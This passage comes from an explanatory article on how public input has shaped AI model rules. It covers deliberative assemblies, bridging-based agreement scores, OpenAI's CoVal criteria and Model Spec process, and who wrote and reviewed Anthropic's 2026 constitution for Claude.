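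Tessler and colleagues also held an online assembly of 200 people demographically representative of Britain. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert evidence and the machine does not check facts, so these shifts could have come from good arguments or from uncorrected mistakes.

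### Whether agreement favours bland rules

A bridging rule selects statements that people on different sides already accept, which could leave only platitudes. Some of the public's constitution is like this, such as the instruction to choose the "most friendly" response. Participants also disagreed little to begin with. On the median statement, the gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points (for example, 87.5 per cent agreeing and 12.5 per cent disagreeing), so an ordinary majority vote would probably have produced a similar constitution.

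But a rule that everyone accepts can still be useful if the developer had overlooked it. The emphasis on disability was missing from Anthropic's standard constitution, and a preference for evidence made the chatbot more willing to say that the moon landing happened. The more serious problem is that a bridging rule gives no guidance on questions that divide people. Community Notes can show nothing in these cases, although the misleading post then stays up without a correction. A chatbot has to respond somehow, even if only by refusing, and its developer decides how.

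*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the public's constitution involved a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because whether minorities are protected depends on whether the software groups them together. Suppose 10 per cent of participants oppose a statement that everyone else supports. If they all belong to the smaller group, support in that group is about 71 per cent, so the GAC is 1 × 0.71 = 0.71 and the statement just misses the cut-off of 0.723. If they are spread evenly over both groups, the GAC is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the statement becomes a rule.

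Other critics question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that maximising consensus can conflict with people's freedom to think and speak for themselves. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. This is a good answer for a discussion but less useful for a decision system, because an accurate report of a split over prisons does not settle whom a judge should release.

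OpenAI's researchers had the same difficulty when they turned the survey responses into scoring criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the result. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including contradictory ones. The shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither view. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

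Both versions correctly predicted an individual's choice between two new answers a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They matched the crowd's overall preference on about 75 per cent of pairs. The criteria therefore describe the group's average taste much better than any one member's.

### Who has the final say

Community Notes gives participants the most direct power, because a note appears once its ratings meet certain conditions, without anyone at X approving it. X still controls those conditions and has tightened them before. The chatbot exercises gave participants less power. Huang and colleagues trained a research model on the public's constitution to compare it with the standard one, but participants could not require Anthropic to use it in a product.

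OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public input. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback has led to many changes. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments give final approval. The company acknowledged in 2025 that the public might not see a process with so many automated steps as legitimate, because those steps may be hard to interpret. Simpler steps would make the process easier to follow, but OpenAI could still reject the result.

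Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles in January 2026 with a much longer document that it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names staff authors and several Claude models in its credits, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers there, but the credits include no mention of a public vote or survey. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic chose the reviewers it consulted, whereas the 2023 trial recruited a sample of the American public.
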